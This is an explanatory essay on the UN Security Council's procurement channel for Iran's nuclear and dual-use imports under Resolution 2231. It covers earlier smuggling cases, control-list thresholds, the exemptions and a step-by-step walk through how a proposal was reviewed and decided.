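# The procurement channel for Iran's nuclear and dual-use imports under Security Council Resolution 2231, and its lessons for vetting AI chips and cloud capacity

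## Why the nuclear deal created an approval procedure for Iran's imports

The procurement channel was the procedure by which the UN Security Council approved or refused sales of nuclear and nuclear-usable goods to Iran between January 2016 and the autumn of 2025. It was part of the 2015 nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), between Iran and China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the European Union also participating. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the other parties agreed to lift sanctions. A government that wanted to let a company sell Iran high-grade carbon fibre, for example, first had to ask the Council for approval. A working group of the deal's parties, including Iran, reviewed the request and advised the Council.

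Before 2016 the Security Council banned many of these sales. It moved from a ban to a permit because of how Iran had bought goods for its nuclear programme and what nuclear inspectors could see.

### How Iran bought for its programme

The most sensitive part of Iran's nuclear programme is uranium enrichment by gas centrifuge, a machine that spins uranium gas at very high speed to separate the lighter isotope from the heavier one. The same centrifuges, working together in large numbers, can make fuel for a power reactor or material for a bomb. Iran began serious work on them in the mid-1980s by searching the open literature, according to an account by the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, based on inspectors' reports. A. Q. Khan had stolen centrifuge designs from the European enrichment company Urenco and built a smuggling network for Pakistan's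 bomb. In 1987, according to openDemocracy, Iranian officials paid him around $3 million for a set of designs in a Dubai hotel room, but Iran still had to find the parts to build the machines.

Iran sought nuclear goods under other names. Albright and Brannan's *Telexes* reproduces messages from the late 1980s that name Kala Naft ("oil goods") as the consignee for a load of ceramic balls, though the real company of that name apparently had no part in the purchase. In the 1990s, the Washington Institute reports, Iran set up front companies, placed orders as if for university research and routed components through third countries. Most of what it obtained in this way came from Khan and other Pakistani sources, and some came from North Korea and China. According to the Wisconsin Project's *A History of Iran's Nuclear Program*, Iran had made progress towards mastering enrichment by 2003, when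 the scope of the programme became clear.

The best public record of the later purchases is the UN Panel of Experts' *Final report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1929* (2014), written by investigators who worked for the Security Council. The report covers 30 cases, all but one of them shipments that states had stopped in third countries. Every item was dual-use, meaning it had ordinary industrial uses as well as nuclear or missile ones. Only three were above the thresholds in the international control lists, which are the technical values (such as a strength or a diameter) at which an item becomes subject to control. States had stopped the rest based on intelligence about who would use them and for what.

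One of the three was 7,200 kg of carbon fibre, on 1,800 bobbins, which authorities seized from a ship bound for the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas in December 2012. The shipping papers named the recipient as a private individual at a street address in Mashhad. In the cases where the Panel had shipping papers, they named an individual in eight, a trading company in five, a freight forwarder in three and a firm connected with petrochemicals in two. In another case, the Panel obtained a contract document for the Arak heavy-water reactor, which worried other governments because such reactors can produce plutonium. The document contained an instruction to define the project's owner as a "Chemical and petrochemical company". The disguise was sensible because Iran has a large petrochemical industry and some valves in a reactor complex resemble those in a refinery.

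Goods below the thresholds were harder to judge. One state stopped several hundred inverters, devices that set the frequency of the current driving a motor. They ran at up to 400 Hz, while Iran's centrifuges need about 1,000 Hz. Several experts told the Panel that upgrading some of the inverters would not be technically difficult, but the manufacturer said it was impossible. The Panel had not settled the question when it reported.

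Iran was also buying fewer finished parts and more of the materials to make them. The Panel reported that Iranian workshops made the rotor of the older IR-1 centrifuge from imported aluminium alloy and its bellows from imported maraging steel, a very strong alloy, and that the newer IR-2m had a rotor of imported carbon fibre. A shipment of aluminium is much less likely to make a customs officer suspicious than a finished rotor is.

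These are only the cases that states caught and chose to report, so they don't show how much got through. For most of the 30, the Panel could not connect the goods with a prohibited user or activity. Some may have been ordinary trade by people who had learned to hide any Iranian connection from banks and suppliers.

The UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1929* (2015) describes a case that shows how little each participant in a sale may know. In 2011 a Finnish manufacturer agreed to sell a frequency converter (another name for an inverter) to an engineering company in Pakistan. The sale needed no Finnish export licence, so the licensing rules gave nobody a reason to stop it. The Pakistani freight forwarder then asked for the recipient on the air waybill to be changed to a company in Tehran. The Finnish forwarder made the change and hid it from the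 manufacturer, which believed that its customer was in Pakistan. The airline refused the cargo because its customs code matched a UN list of prohibited items. The forwarders then sent it to a trading company in Dubai, where customs officers impounded it because its papers were inconsistent.

### What inspectors could not see

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programs, works mainly from states' declarations. A state lists its nuclear material and where it is kept, and inspectors check that none has gone missing. The UN Panel of Experts noted that in February 2015 the IAEA could verify that Iran had not diverted its declared material, but could not confirm that the declarations were complete.

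Purchases matter because centrifuge parts contain no uranium, so nuclear material accounting does not cover them. A stock of rotors in an undeclared workshop would not affect the accounts until somebody fed uranium gas into the finished machines. Under the interim agreement that preceded the JCPOA, inspectors had regular access to the places where Iran made and stored centrifuges, but only those that Iran had declared, and Iran had used undeclared sites before. Dawn's *Iran made its own centrifuges* describes one in Tehran, Kalaye Electric ("electric goods"), where Iran was quietly making centrifuges before inspectors detected it.

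Good inspection of known sites also makes a secret site more attractive to a state that intends to cheat. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019) says the IAEA would almost certainly detect an attempt to make bomb material at the known facilities, so Iran would probably use covert ones. Albright and Stricker (2017), in *Status of the Iran Nuclear Deal's Procurement Channel*, give this as the main reason to monitor imports. They argue that an effective channel would provide confidence that Iran was not acquiring or stockpiling goods for a hidden centrifuge plant, or for a rapid expansion if the deal collapsed. They consider such activities particularly hard for inspectors to detect, even with the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives the IAEA wider information and access.

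A permit system can indirectly help even against a buyer equipping a secret plant, who would not apply for permission. Once a lawful route exists for every listed item, any purchase outside it is itself a breach. A government that discovers one need not first prove what the goods were for, which is where the Panel's investigations had often stalled. The benefit depends on somebody noticing the purchase.

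### The ban and its investigators

In July 2006, the Security Council first demanded that Iran suspend enrichment, but it imposed no sanctions. When Iran did not comply, the Council adopted Resolution 1737 on 23 December 2006. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran*, the resolution required all states to prevent the supply to Iran of designated nuclear and missile goods that could be used for enrichment, reprocessing (the extraction of plutonium from spent fuel), heavy-water work or the development of nuclear delivery systems. Exporters could still supply goods not itemised on the control lists if they followed certain guidelines, arranged controls on the end user and notified the 1737 Committee, a new Council committee that oversaw the sanctions.

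Three further rounds of sanctions followed. In the last, Resolution 1929 of June 2010, the Council called on states to inspect suspect cargo and asked the Secretary-General to appoint the eight-member Panel of Experts. The Panel examined seized goods, traced companies and made recommendations, but it could not punish anyone. In the year to June 2014, it consulted 32 states and made five inspection visits. Outsiders know about the carbon fibre and the inverters because the Panel's final reports were public.

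By 2015 the UN Panel of Experts had gone a full reporting year, its last, without receiving any new reports of violations, and it could not say why with confidence. Iran might have been buying less, or governments might have withheld reports to avoid disrupting the negotiations. Some states told the Panel that Iran's methods had not really changed, but gave it no evidence. In April 2015 the United Kingdom informed the Panel of an active Iranian nuclear procurement network, too late for it to investigate. The procurement channel therefore began without an agreed account of how much illicit buying continued.

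In 2014 the UN Panel of Experts also warned that a settlement might leave Iran with some enrichment while the Security Council's resolutions still prohibited states from supplying it. The Panel recommended that states receive guidance, on nuclear-related procurement in particular. A ban made sense while the Council was demanding that enrichment stop, but much less once the major powers had agreed that a limited amount could continue.

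### From a ban to a permit

The UN Security Council endorsed the JCPOA on 20 July 2015 in *Resolution 2231 (2015)*. The earlier resolutions would end as soon as the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken its first agreed steps. Instead of being banned from making nuclear-related sales, states would then need the Council to approve them "in advance and on a case-by-case basis" (Oyarzun Marchesi, 2016, *Six-month report of the Facilitator*).

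Resolution 2231 changed what a reviewer had to decide. The ban required refusing an item if it would serve Iranian enrichment, whereas the resolution allowed the same item to go to the same programme if the transfer fitted the deal's limits. The UN Security Council asked reviewers to examine requests "with a view to recommending approval where consistent with this resolution", so that Iran could get the goods its permitted nuclear activities required. In the same paragraph, it also encouraged "detailed and thorough review". The two aims conflict whenever a reviewer is short of time or information.

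Iran wanted lawful trade and an end to its special status. Its stated aim in the preface to the JCPOA is a peaceful nuclear programme that develops at a reasonable pace into a commercial one. Iran had wanted all sanctions to end completely, according to Sievers and Daws (2016), in *Security Council establishes a mechanism for tasks related to the Iran JCPOA*, and accepted the remaining controls on condition, in effect, that they did not look like sanctions. Diplomats called the controls "restrictions" and avoided setting up a committee, because the Council normally creates one for each sanctions regime. Iran also insisted that the exporting state be responsible for seeking approval, according to the Washington Institute's *Iran's Procurement Channel (Part 1)*.

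The other parties wanted to see what Iran was importing. The Washington Institute's analysts call this "much-needed transparency", given Iran's earlier conduct. Albright and Stricker also describe an unstated purpose, which was to keep Iran from using its new freedom to trade to equip its missile and conventional arms programmes. The stated purpose of the resolution's paragraphs on the channel is to supply goods for permitted activities, and they contain nothing as explicit as the aims these analysts describe. The case for the channel as a means of detection comes largely from analysts, and Albright and Stricker thought its rules were too weak.

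The Panel of Experts and the committee ceased to exist on 16 January 2016, known as Implementation Day, when the IAEA sent the Council its confirmation and the old resolutions lapsed. Sievers and Daws found that the Council did not announce the committee's end in the document setting up the new arrangements, but only left it off a revised list of subsidiary bodies. The Council asked a division of the UN Secretariat to support the new system and the Secretary-General to report on it every six months, but it created no new panel of investigators.

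### The bodies and the main terms

The participants in the JCPOA oversaw the deal through the Joint Commission. The commission's Procurement Working Group reviewed every request a state made to the Security Council, formally called a proposal. According to the JCPOA's *Annex IV* (from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service), the six powers and Iran each had a say in the group. The EU's foreign policy chief served as coordinator and took no part in decisions on transfers. Companies could not apply directly, so an exporter had to go to its own government, which could then submit a proposal, according to the Procurement Working Group's *Information on the Procurement Channel* (2017).

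The Security Council selected one of its members each year as Facilitator, to oversee the implementation of Resolution 2231 and handle the Council's side of the work. The first Facilitator was Spain's ambassador, Román Oyarzun Marchesi, who had chaired the old sanctions committee until it ended.

Most of the goods that needed approval were on two lists from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of states that coordinate their export controls. The Part 1 list covers goods made for nuclear use, such as reactor equipment, and the Part 2 list covers dual-use goods such as carbon fibre and precision machine tools.

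Snapback was the procedure for restoring the old sanctions. Any state in the deal could trigger it by notifying the Council that another party was seriously failing to meet its commitments. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted, or they would return. A permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing that resolution, and the others could not veto their return. Their return would also end the procurement channel.

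The channel's main dates are these:

- **16 January 2016:** The channel opens. Oyarzun Marchesi receives the first proposal on 26 April, and the state that sent it withdraws it on 1 June.
- **May 2018:** The United States leaves the JCPOA and loses its place in the working group.
- **28 May 2025:** The Council's president forwards the Joint Commission's nineteenth report on the channel, as the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 28 May 2025 from the President of the Security Council* (2025) records, because the Council has no Facilitator.
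- **28 August 2025:** France, Germany and the United Kingdom start snapback. The Arms Control Association dates the return of the old resolutions to 28 September.
- **18 October 2025:** Resolution 2231 reaches its original expiry date, ten years after the JCPOA's Adoption Day. For states that do not accept the September snapback as valid, this is when the channel ended.

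## Which goods and services needed approval, and which were exempt

Two texts defined what the channel covered, and they differ slightly. The first is paragraph 2 of Annex B to Resolution 2231. Annex B began as a statement by the six powers and the EU, and the UN Security Council made most of it, including paragraph 2, binding on "all States without exception". The second is section 6.1 of the JCPOA's Annex IV, which Iran had agreed to and which set out what the Joint Commission would review. The UN Security Council (2016) undertook in January of that year to act on proposals under both. Where the texts conflict, the resolution prevails, because section 6.1 applies "except as otherwise provided" by the resolution.

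### Goods, services and stakes abroad

Paragraph 2 mainly covers the goods and technology on the Part 1 and Part 2 lists. A state needed the Council's approval before these goods left its territory for Iran. It also needed approval before its nationals sold them to Iran or its ships or aircraft carried them there, wherever the goods had come from. The rule would have covered a German dealer's sale to Iran of a listed machine tool from a warehouse in Dubai, as well as a sale through a middleman in a third country. The lists apply to both new and second-hand equipment. The Procurement Working Group told states that they needed approval even for a machine going to Iran temporarily for an exhibition, though it promised to try to handle such cases quickly.

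The resolution named specific editions of the two lists and allowed for later ones "as updated by the Security Council". A change the suppliers agreed on therefore did not bind other states until the Council adopted it. By September 2017, the working group's guidance referred to newer editions of both lists.

Paragraph 2 also covered technical assistance, training, investment, brokering and finance connected with the supply, manufacture or use of these goods. The word "manufacture" mattered because Iran had been moving from buying finished parts to making its own. An engineer who taught an Iranian workshop to wind carbon-fibre rotors would have needed clearance even if he brought no goods into the country. Once the Council had approved a sale, states could treat services directly tied to it, such as payment, transport and insurance, as approved too, provided they sent in the details beforehand.

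Finally, a state needed approval before it let Iran, its nationals or companies under their control invest in uranium mining on its territory, or in a business producing or using nuclear materials and technology on the Part 1 list. The resolution gives no reason for this requirement. A plausible one is that a stake in a foreign mine or fuel company could give Iran uranium or know-how without a shipment that customs could stop.

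The approval requirement covered a wide range of goods and services. Two months after the channel opened, the Wisconsin Project's *New Guidance on U.N. Procurement Channel Raises Larger Questions about Iran Deal* warned that the volume of requests could put enormous stress on the working group, but states sent very few.

### Classifying a frequency changer

Most entries on the Part 2 list describe goods by measurable values. The working group's 2017 guidance used the edition that the IAEA published on the suppliers' behalf in the circular *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016). The list covers maraging steel that can reach a tensile strength of 1,950 megapascals, unless every dimension of the piece is 75 mm or less. It covers aluminium alloy only if the alloy both reaches a strength of 460 megapascals and is in the form of a tube or cylinder more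 than 75 mm across.

The entry for frequency changers, called inverters or converters in the earlier seizure cases, covers a device only if it meets three criteria. It must have a multiphase output of at least 40 volt-amperes, about what an old light bulb draws. It must also operate at 600 Hz or more and hold its frequency to better than 0.2 per cent, which at 1,000 Hz means a drift of less than 2 Hz. The table applies the entry to two hypothetical models that differ in one respect.

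| Characteristic | Part 2 entry | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiphase output power | 40 VA or more | 500 VA | 500 VA |
| Operating frequency | 600 Hz or more | up to 1,000 Hz | up to 590 Hz |
| Frequency control | better than 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Result | all three required | on the list: approval needed | off the list: catch-all rule only |

Model A needed approval for any customer, including a car factory, while Model B needed it only if the exporting state had a particular reason for concern.

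Some products are harder to classify. Model B might be the same machine as Model A with a limit set in its software. Under the notes to the entry, the exporting government decides whether such a device meets the listed values, "taking into account hardware and software constraints". Software specially designed to lift the limit has its own entries on the list, so a supplier that had sent the limited machine would still have needed approval to send the unlocking software later. A frequency changer built into a larger machine counts only if it would meet the listed values once removed and is the main thing of value in the sale. Manufacturers sell qualifying devices as generators, test equipment, power supplies and variable speed drives, so the product name is little help in identifying them. Frequency changers specially designed for gas centrifuges fall under Part 1.

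The threshold is a compromise. It is well below the frequency that Iran's centrifuges need, but it leaves many industrial drives uncontrolled, and a competent engineer might be able to improve some of them. The experts and the manufacturer disagreed about whether this was possible with the seized inverters.

### The catch-all rule

Whether Model B needed approval depended on the exporting state's judgement. The resolution required approval for an unlisted item "if the State determines" that it could contribute to reprocessing, enrichment or heavy-water work inconsistent with the JCPOA, but it did not specify how states should decide. The suppliers' guidelines for listed goods include some sensible tests, such as whether an item suits its stated use, whether that use suits the buyer, and whether the buyer has a history of clandestine purchasing. A licensing officer who applied them would probably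 pass Model B for a known car-parts plant that could show which machine needed it, but would have reason to question an order for several hundred from a trading company.

Annex IV has a broader version of the rule, covering any item that could contribute to "activities inconsistent with the JCPOA", with no mention of enrichment or the other two. According to the text published by the EEAS, the deal also required the Joint Commission's prior approval for certain multi-point detonation systems and high-speed cameras suited to developing a nuclear explosive, even for non-nuclear purposes. An unlisted component for one of those could help Iran break the deal without having anything to do with enrichment, so its sale would need approval under Annex IV but not under the resolution's own wording. The official paperwork used both versions, with the narrow wording in a tick-box on the application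 form approved by the Joint Commission (2016) and the broad wording in the working group's 2017 guidance. A state outside the JCPOA could fairly have said that only the narrow wording bound it.

Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group already had a catch-all duty, but it concerned unlisted goods that were or might be intended for a nuclear explosive activity. The resolution's rule was easier to trigger, because an item only had to be capable of contributing to fuel-cycle work inconsistent with the nuclear deal. The rule also applied to states with few or no export controls, but it was weak there because, as worded, a state had to apply for approval only if it had determined that an unlisted item could contribute to such work. A state that never considered the question had no duty to apply. Albright and Stricker doubted that companies and officials in such countries would recognise even a listed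 item. They proposed that the United States and its allies list the unlisted goods Iran most often sought and send the list to every UN member.

A government unsure whether a sale needed approval through the channel could ask the working group. The Joint Commission allowed the group to advise, but only by consensus, so any member, including Iran, could block an answer. Either way, the government kept the right to decide for itself.

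The catch-all rule was very important because it alone would have covered most of the goods in the seizures that the UN Panel of Experts described in 2014, had the channel existed at the time.

### The exemptions and the two kinds of notice

The resolution exempted some transfers from approval, including certain supplies for light-water reactors, the ordinary type of power reactor, like Iran's at Bushehr. States could supply these reactors with equipment on the Part 1 list, and with low-enriched uranium if it was already inside assembled fuel elements. They could also supply Part 2 goods, but "only when for exclusive use" in such reactors. Low-enriched uranium in any other form still needed approval, as did a listed valve that Bushehr would share with another plant.

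The other group consisted of three projects under the deal:

- **Fordow:** the modification of two cascades (linked sets of centrifuges) at the Fordow enrichment plant, so that they would separate stable isotopes of other elements instead of enriching uranium.
- **Arak:** the rebuilding of the heavy-water reactor to a design agreed with the other parties.
- **Uranium swaps:** the export of Iran's enriched uranium above its 300 kg limit in return for natural uranium.

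For these projects, the exemption covered training, finance and other services as well as goods, but it too was narrow in places. Natural uranium was exempt when Iran received it in exchange for enriched uranium. But Albright and Stricker report that when Russia wanted to pay for Iranian heavy water with yellowcake, a natural uranium concentrate, it submitted a proposal, which the Council approved.

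Exempt goods were still subject to conditions, most of which also applied to goods the Council had approved. The exporting state had to meet the suppliers' guidelines. For dual-use goods, these call for a statement from the user of what the goods are for and where they will be, a promise not to use them for nuclear explosives or in fuel-cycle plants outside IAEA safeguards, and an assurance that they will not be transferred to another country without the supplier's consent. The state also had to have, and be able to exercise, a right to verify the goods' use in Iran. If the goods were on either list, it had to notify the IAEA within ten days of the transfer. Work on the three projects also had to be "strictly in accordance with the JCPOA".

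The two groups had different notification deadlines. For light-water reactors, the exporting state had to notify the Council *within ten days of* the supply, so the notice could arrive after the goods. For the three projects, it had to notify both the Council and the Joint Commission *ten days in advance*. The UN Security Council's Facilitator set the two deadlines side by side in a March 2016 presentation, presumably because they are easy to confuse. If a fuel-charging machine left for Bushehr on 20 June, the exporting state had until 30 June to notify the Council. For parts shipped to Arak on the same day, the deadline was 10 June.

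Paragraph 2 required advance notice of a transfer but not approval, and it gave nobody the power to stop a notified transfer. Other governments had ten days to read the notice and complain before the transfer took place. Under Annex IV, any party to the deal could take a purchase it thought inconsistent with the JCPOA to the Joint Commission's dispute procedure. If notice had come after the transfer, the goods would already have been in Iran by the time a government complained.

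The drafters meant the whole channel to move to advance notice eventually. If the IAEA had reached its Broader Conclusion, that all nuclear material in Iran remained in peaceful activities, the approval requirement would have been suspended immediately, and states would have needed only to give ten working days' notice of each transfer.

### Whether Fordow and Arak should have been exempt

*The Iran Nuclear Deal's Procurement Channel* (Albright and Stricker, 2016) listed the exemptions for Fordow and Arak among the "troubling compromises" already made. In a later report, Albright and Stricker argued that these exemptions defeated the channel's basic purpose, which was to put sales to the sensitive parts of Iran's programme under international control. They were less worried about Bushehr.

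Albright and Stricker's main concern about Fordow was the transfer of knowledge. Russia was to help Iran convert the centrifuge cascades there to separate stable isotopes, and in the first phase it was studying, in Russia, how Iran could use the existing machines. One notification concerned an Iranian delegation travelling to Russia to discuss the technology. Centrifuges that separate stable isotopes work on the same principle as those that enrich uranium, and Albright and Stricker thought such visits could pass on sensitive centrifuge technology without the working group knowing. In the second phase Russia would send goods, again with notice only. At Arak, China would do the initial design work and parts would follow outside the channel. Albright and Stricker added that Russia and China had obstructed earlier UN investigations into Iran and North Korea, so their notifications might be incomplete.

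The 2016 summary overstates the exemption by treating the whole Fordow plant as exempt. The resolution exempts only what is "directly related to the necessary modification of two cascades", so listed goods for anything else at Fordow still needed approval. Albright and Stricker also blame the exemptions on Russian and Chinese pressure, in a passage that begins with Russia's conduct in the channel's first year. This could suggest that the exemptions were conceded after the deal, but they were already in the resolution that the Council adopted in July 2015. However, the supplying state, which Albright and Stricker did not trust, decided whether an item was directly related to the work.

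The exemptions covered work that the deal itself provided for. Iran had to carry out several of the Fordow provisions before the IAEA could confirm its first steps and the old sanctions could end. Foreign suppliers could hardly help while those sanctions banned the sale of the equipment, so the resolution also exempted the same three projects from the old sanctions. That exemption would stay in force if snapback restored the sanctions, so on paper it outlasted the channel. The swaps gave Iran a way to stay under its uranium limit. Because the working group approved proposals by consensus, a requirement to submit each part would have let any one member hold up work that all of them had agreed should happen.

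The Joint Commission also had control at another stage, though much more at Arak than at Fordow. Under Annex IV it had to approve the final design of the rebuilt Arak reactor and its laboratories before construction began, and the design of the reactor's fuel. This approval determined what kind of reactor the parts could lawfully be used to build, though it did not check individual shipments. For Fordow the commission was only to receive information about the projects and the plans for isotope production. The exemption is therefore easier to defend for Arak than for Fordow, where the work was closest to enrichment and the commission had less say beforehand.

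Albright and Stricker's remedy was to have Russia and China report their intended transfers in detail to the working group, where any member could block one. This would in effect have required approval for those transfers. A longer notice period, with a full list of parts and visits, would have been a smaller change that met some of their concern with less burden on the projects. The issue mattered because states kept using the exempt route while the approval route was idle. Over some months from late June 2022, the UN Security Council (2022) recorded eight new notifications and no newly approved proposals.

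### Military and missile end users

Many Part 2 goods are as useful in a missile factory as in a centrifuge workshop. The resolution required approval for all of them, whatever their use, but Annex IV assigns review of them to the working group "if the end-use will be for Iran's nuclear programme" or for a "non-nuclear civilian end-use", and does not mention military users.

This issue arose in December 2015, during a trial run of the working group's procedures before the channel opened. According to Albright and Stricker, Iran argued, with Russian support, that anything military was outside the group's authority. Under that reading, if the group discovered that a supposedly civilian buyer was a front for the missile industry, it could not stop the sale and could only refer the matter to the Security Council. Albright and Stricker interviewed unnamed officials from several governments, and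 their report does not include Iran's or Russia's own statement of its position.

Iran's reading has some support in the text and is consistent with the paperwork. The application form has two boxes for the end use, the nuclear programme and "non-nuclear civilian", so a truthful military buyer could have ticked neither. Only Iran's atomic energy organisation or its industry ministry could sign the end-use certificate. But the same facts support the opposite conclusion, that the channel had no lawful route for military sales because the parties did not intend to approve any. That reading fits the resolution better, because the resolution prevails over Annex IV and makes no exception for goods with a military use.

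The Joint Commission's rules of January 2016 partly accommodated Iran's position. If the six powers and Iran decided that a proposal fell outside section 6.1, the coordinator could return it to the Council without a recommendation. But they all had to agree, so a member that suspected a military buyer could refuse and vote against the proposal instead. Under the resolution, a sale went through automatically only if the Joint Commission had recommended it. The Council would have had to approve a returned proposal itself, and Albright and Stricker expected the United States to block it there.

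Missiles and conventional arms also had separate rules. Under paragraph 4 of Annex B, the Security Council itself had to approve the supply of any goods on a missile-related list, and of unlisted goods that the supplying state thought could help Iran develop nuclear delivery systems. Paragraph 5 set the same requirement for tanks, combat aircraft, warships and other major weapons. The Joint Commission had no part in either process. The working group advised that an item on both the missile list and a nuclear list went through the procurement channel, so the group was bound to see some goods with an obvious missile use.

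The rule on arms expired in October 2020 and the rule on missiles in October 2023, both before the channel did. For the channel's last two years, paragraph 2 was the only part of Annex B that still required the Council's approval before a state sold a listed machine tool to an Iranian missile plant. Iran's argument had made little difference to the other parties in 2015, but after October 2023 it would have left the only body set up to review such a sale without the authority to do so.

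## How a proposal was decided, step by step

Suppose that in 2017 a German company agrees to sell a computer-controlled milling machine to an Iranian car maker, which wants it to cut engine parts. The machine is precise enough to be on the Part 2 list, so the sale needs the Security Council's approval. This invented sale resembles many of the real ones. Albright and Stricker counted 16 proposals up to mid-June 2017, about two thirds of them from Germany. The goods included a range of machine tools, and six proposals named the Iranian car industry as the end user. Albright and Stricker also warned that Iran and other states had used car companies as fronts for buying nuclear, missile and military goods.

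### From the company to the Council

The company applies to the German export-control authority under German law. The UN rules set no time limit for this stage, so German officials can question the company and look into the buyer for as long as they need. If they are satisfied, the German government emails a proposal to the Security Council.

The proposal has to be in one of the UN's six official languages. German is not one of them, so Germany would probably write in English, the working group's language. If a proposal arrives in another official language, the UN Secretariat translates it before the review period begins.

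Only one government had to apply, even if a Dutch forwarder was shipping the machine through Turkey. According to the Procurement Working Group, the first state that needed approval submitted the proposal and named the other parties, and the Council's approval then covered them too. Germany could include spare parts and a training course for the operators in the same proposal. But the working group decided on each proposal as a whole, so one doubtful item could prevent approval of the others.

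Under its rules, the group gave no preliminary decisions, but governments could still find out informally whether it was likely to approve a proposal. Kazakhstan considered selling Iran 950 tonnes of natural uranium. According to Albright and Stricker's sources, the six powers advised Kazakhstan not to submit a proposal because they would not approve it. Kazakhstan never submitted one, so there was no refusal to record.

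### What the file had to contain

Annex IV, in the text published by the EEAS, lists the information that every proposal needed:

- a description of the item
- the exporter's name, address, telephone number and email address
- the same details for the importer in Iran
- a statement of what the item was for and where it would be used, with an end-use certificate signed by an Iranian authority
- the export licence number
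- the contract date
- details of the transport

The state could send the last three items later, as long as they arrived before the goods left. The Joint Commission also produced an application form, which had space for the end user's details if the importer was buying for somebody else. The state used the form to confirm that it had met the suppliers' guidelines and had a right to verify the goods' use. States had to supply this information, but they did not have to use the form. The price and technical documents were optional.

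The form's explanatory notes warn against descriptions that are too general, such as "tools", or that give only a product name. For the milling machine, a useful description would give the list entry and the values that put the machine on the list, such as how accurately it positions the cutting tool. A reviewer could then judge whether the car maker needed a machine that good.

The end-use certificate needed two signatures. The car maker promised not to use the machine, or any copy of it, for weapons of mass destruction, their delivery systems or any purpose it had not declared. An official at Iran's industry ministry then confirmed the stated use and promised that nobody would transfer the machine within Iran without Germany's consent. For goods going to the nuclear programme, the atomic energy organisation signed instead. The certificate had to state where the machine would be located,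 because a company might buy through an office in one city and run its factory in another. Under the notes, digital signatures were not allowed, and unfamiliar abbreviations in the buyer's name could delay a proposal or cause it to fail.

The certificate recorded promises made by the buyer and its own government, so independent information about the car maker had to come from German officials or the other governments in the working group.

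The working group told states that it would probably refuse incomplete proposals. If the buyer, quantity or place of use changed during the review, Germany might have to start again, but it could report a new contract date or a different ship without doing so.

### The timetable

The UN Secretariat sends the German file to the EU coordinator and all Security Council members. The coordinator has one working day to pass it to the working group, and the review period starts then. If the machine were for Iran's nuclear programme, the coordinator would also send the file to the IAEA, which could attend the meeting as an observer. This machine is for a car maker, so the IAEA does not receive the file. Only one of the first 16 proposals named the nuclear industry as its end user, so the IAEA would have received few of the files.

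The working group normally met every three weeks, so it could discuss each proposal at least once during the first 20 working days. The table shows the longest route a proposal could take.

| Stage | Working days | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| First review by the working group | 20 | 20 |
| Extension, if any member asks for one | 10 | 30 |
| After a refusal, time for two members to ask for referral to the Joint Commission | 5 | 35 |
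| Review by the Joint Commission | 10 | 45 |
| Final step at the Security Council | 5 | 50 |

Fifty working days is ten weeks, not counting holidays and the day or so that each handover took. The two governing texts differ on how long a recommendation could take. In Resolution 2231, the UN Security Council requested one within 20 working days, or 30 if extended, and made no allowance for referral. Annex IV gave the coordinator up to 45 working days. Because the resolution only "requests" the shorter time, a referral would not have broken a binding rule.

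A proposal that nobody refused took much less time. If the members used the whole first review, the process took 25 working days, or five weeks, including the Council's five days. With the extension, it took 35 working days, or seven weeks. In theory, every member could approve the milling machine on the first day, and the coordinator would then send the recommendation on at once. The whole process would take little more than a week, nearly all of it the Council's five days.

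In July 2017 the Facilitator told UN members that the process took 46 calendar days in practice, from the submission of a proposal to the notification of the Council's decision, according to the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2017). The figure is presumably an average, though the slide does not label it as one or give a range. By then the Council had approved 12 of the 18 proposals it had received, states had withdrawn three, and three were pending. The Council had refused none, so the average can cover at most the 12 approvals.

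Forty-six calendar days is about 33 working days, which falls between the five-week and seven-week routes but closer to the seven-week one. Subtracting the Council's five days and a day or two for handovers leaves the working group about 26 or 27 working days, so its members seem to have gone past the first 20 days quite often. Translation could account for some of the extra time, because it took place after the state submitted its proposal but before the review period began.

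### One refusal, silence and Iran's vote

All seven governments in the working group, including Iran's, had to agree to Germany's proposal for the milling machine. The rules did not require Germany to recuse itself.

Each member had 20 working days to approve the proposal, reject it or ask for more time. If all seven approved, the coordinator sent the Council a positive recommendation. A single refusal blocked the proposal. If no member had refused by day 30, the coordinator treated any who had not replied as having consented.

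Suppose that six members approve the machine and the United Kingdom does not reply. On day 30 the proposal goes forward with a positive recommendation, though a British refusal as late as day 29 would prevent this. Neither Annex IV nor the Joint Commission's rules treat silence at the first deadline, day 20, as consent, so the natural reading is that the proposal stayed open until day 30. A member that missed the first deadline would thus have gained ten more days without asking for them.

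Under the Joint Commission's rules, a request to extend the review had no effect if any member had already refused the proposal by day 20. For example, if France refused on day 12 and the United States wanted longer to investigate, the review would still end on day 20.

After a refusal, any two members had five working days to refer the proposal to the Joint Commission. The commission also decided by consensus, and the refusing government was a member, so the others had ten working days to change its mind but could not outvote it. If they failed, or if nobody asked for a referral, the Council received a negative recommendation. Under the rules, the refusing member "should provide relevant information" about its reasons, subject to protecting confidential information, but it did not have to prove that the car maker was a front.

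Iran had a vote on purchases by its own companies, but that vote had little effect on a single purchase. Iran could not override another member's refusal, and it had little reason to refuse a purchase that its own ministry had certified. It could, however, force a referral if one other member joined it.

Iran's seat mattered more for the channel's rules and for what Iran could learn. The Joint Commission could change its procedures only by consensus, so Iran could prevent a longer review period or a stricter form. Iran also received each proposal, and the coordinator told all members which of them had approved or refused it. If the United Kingdom blocked the milling machine, Iran would know that the British had doubts about the car maker. A government whose doubts came from secret intelligence therefore had good reason to explain as little as possible, which made its refusal harder for the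 other members to judge and for Germany to answer.

### Whether one Council member could stop a sale

Once the working group had recommended the sale, the file returned to the Security Council. Under paragraph 16 of Resolution 2231, a recommendation is "deemed to be approved unless the Security Council adopts a resolution to reject" it within five working days. A single member therefore could not block the sale alone, although published analyses give different impressions on this point.

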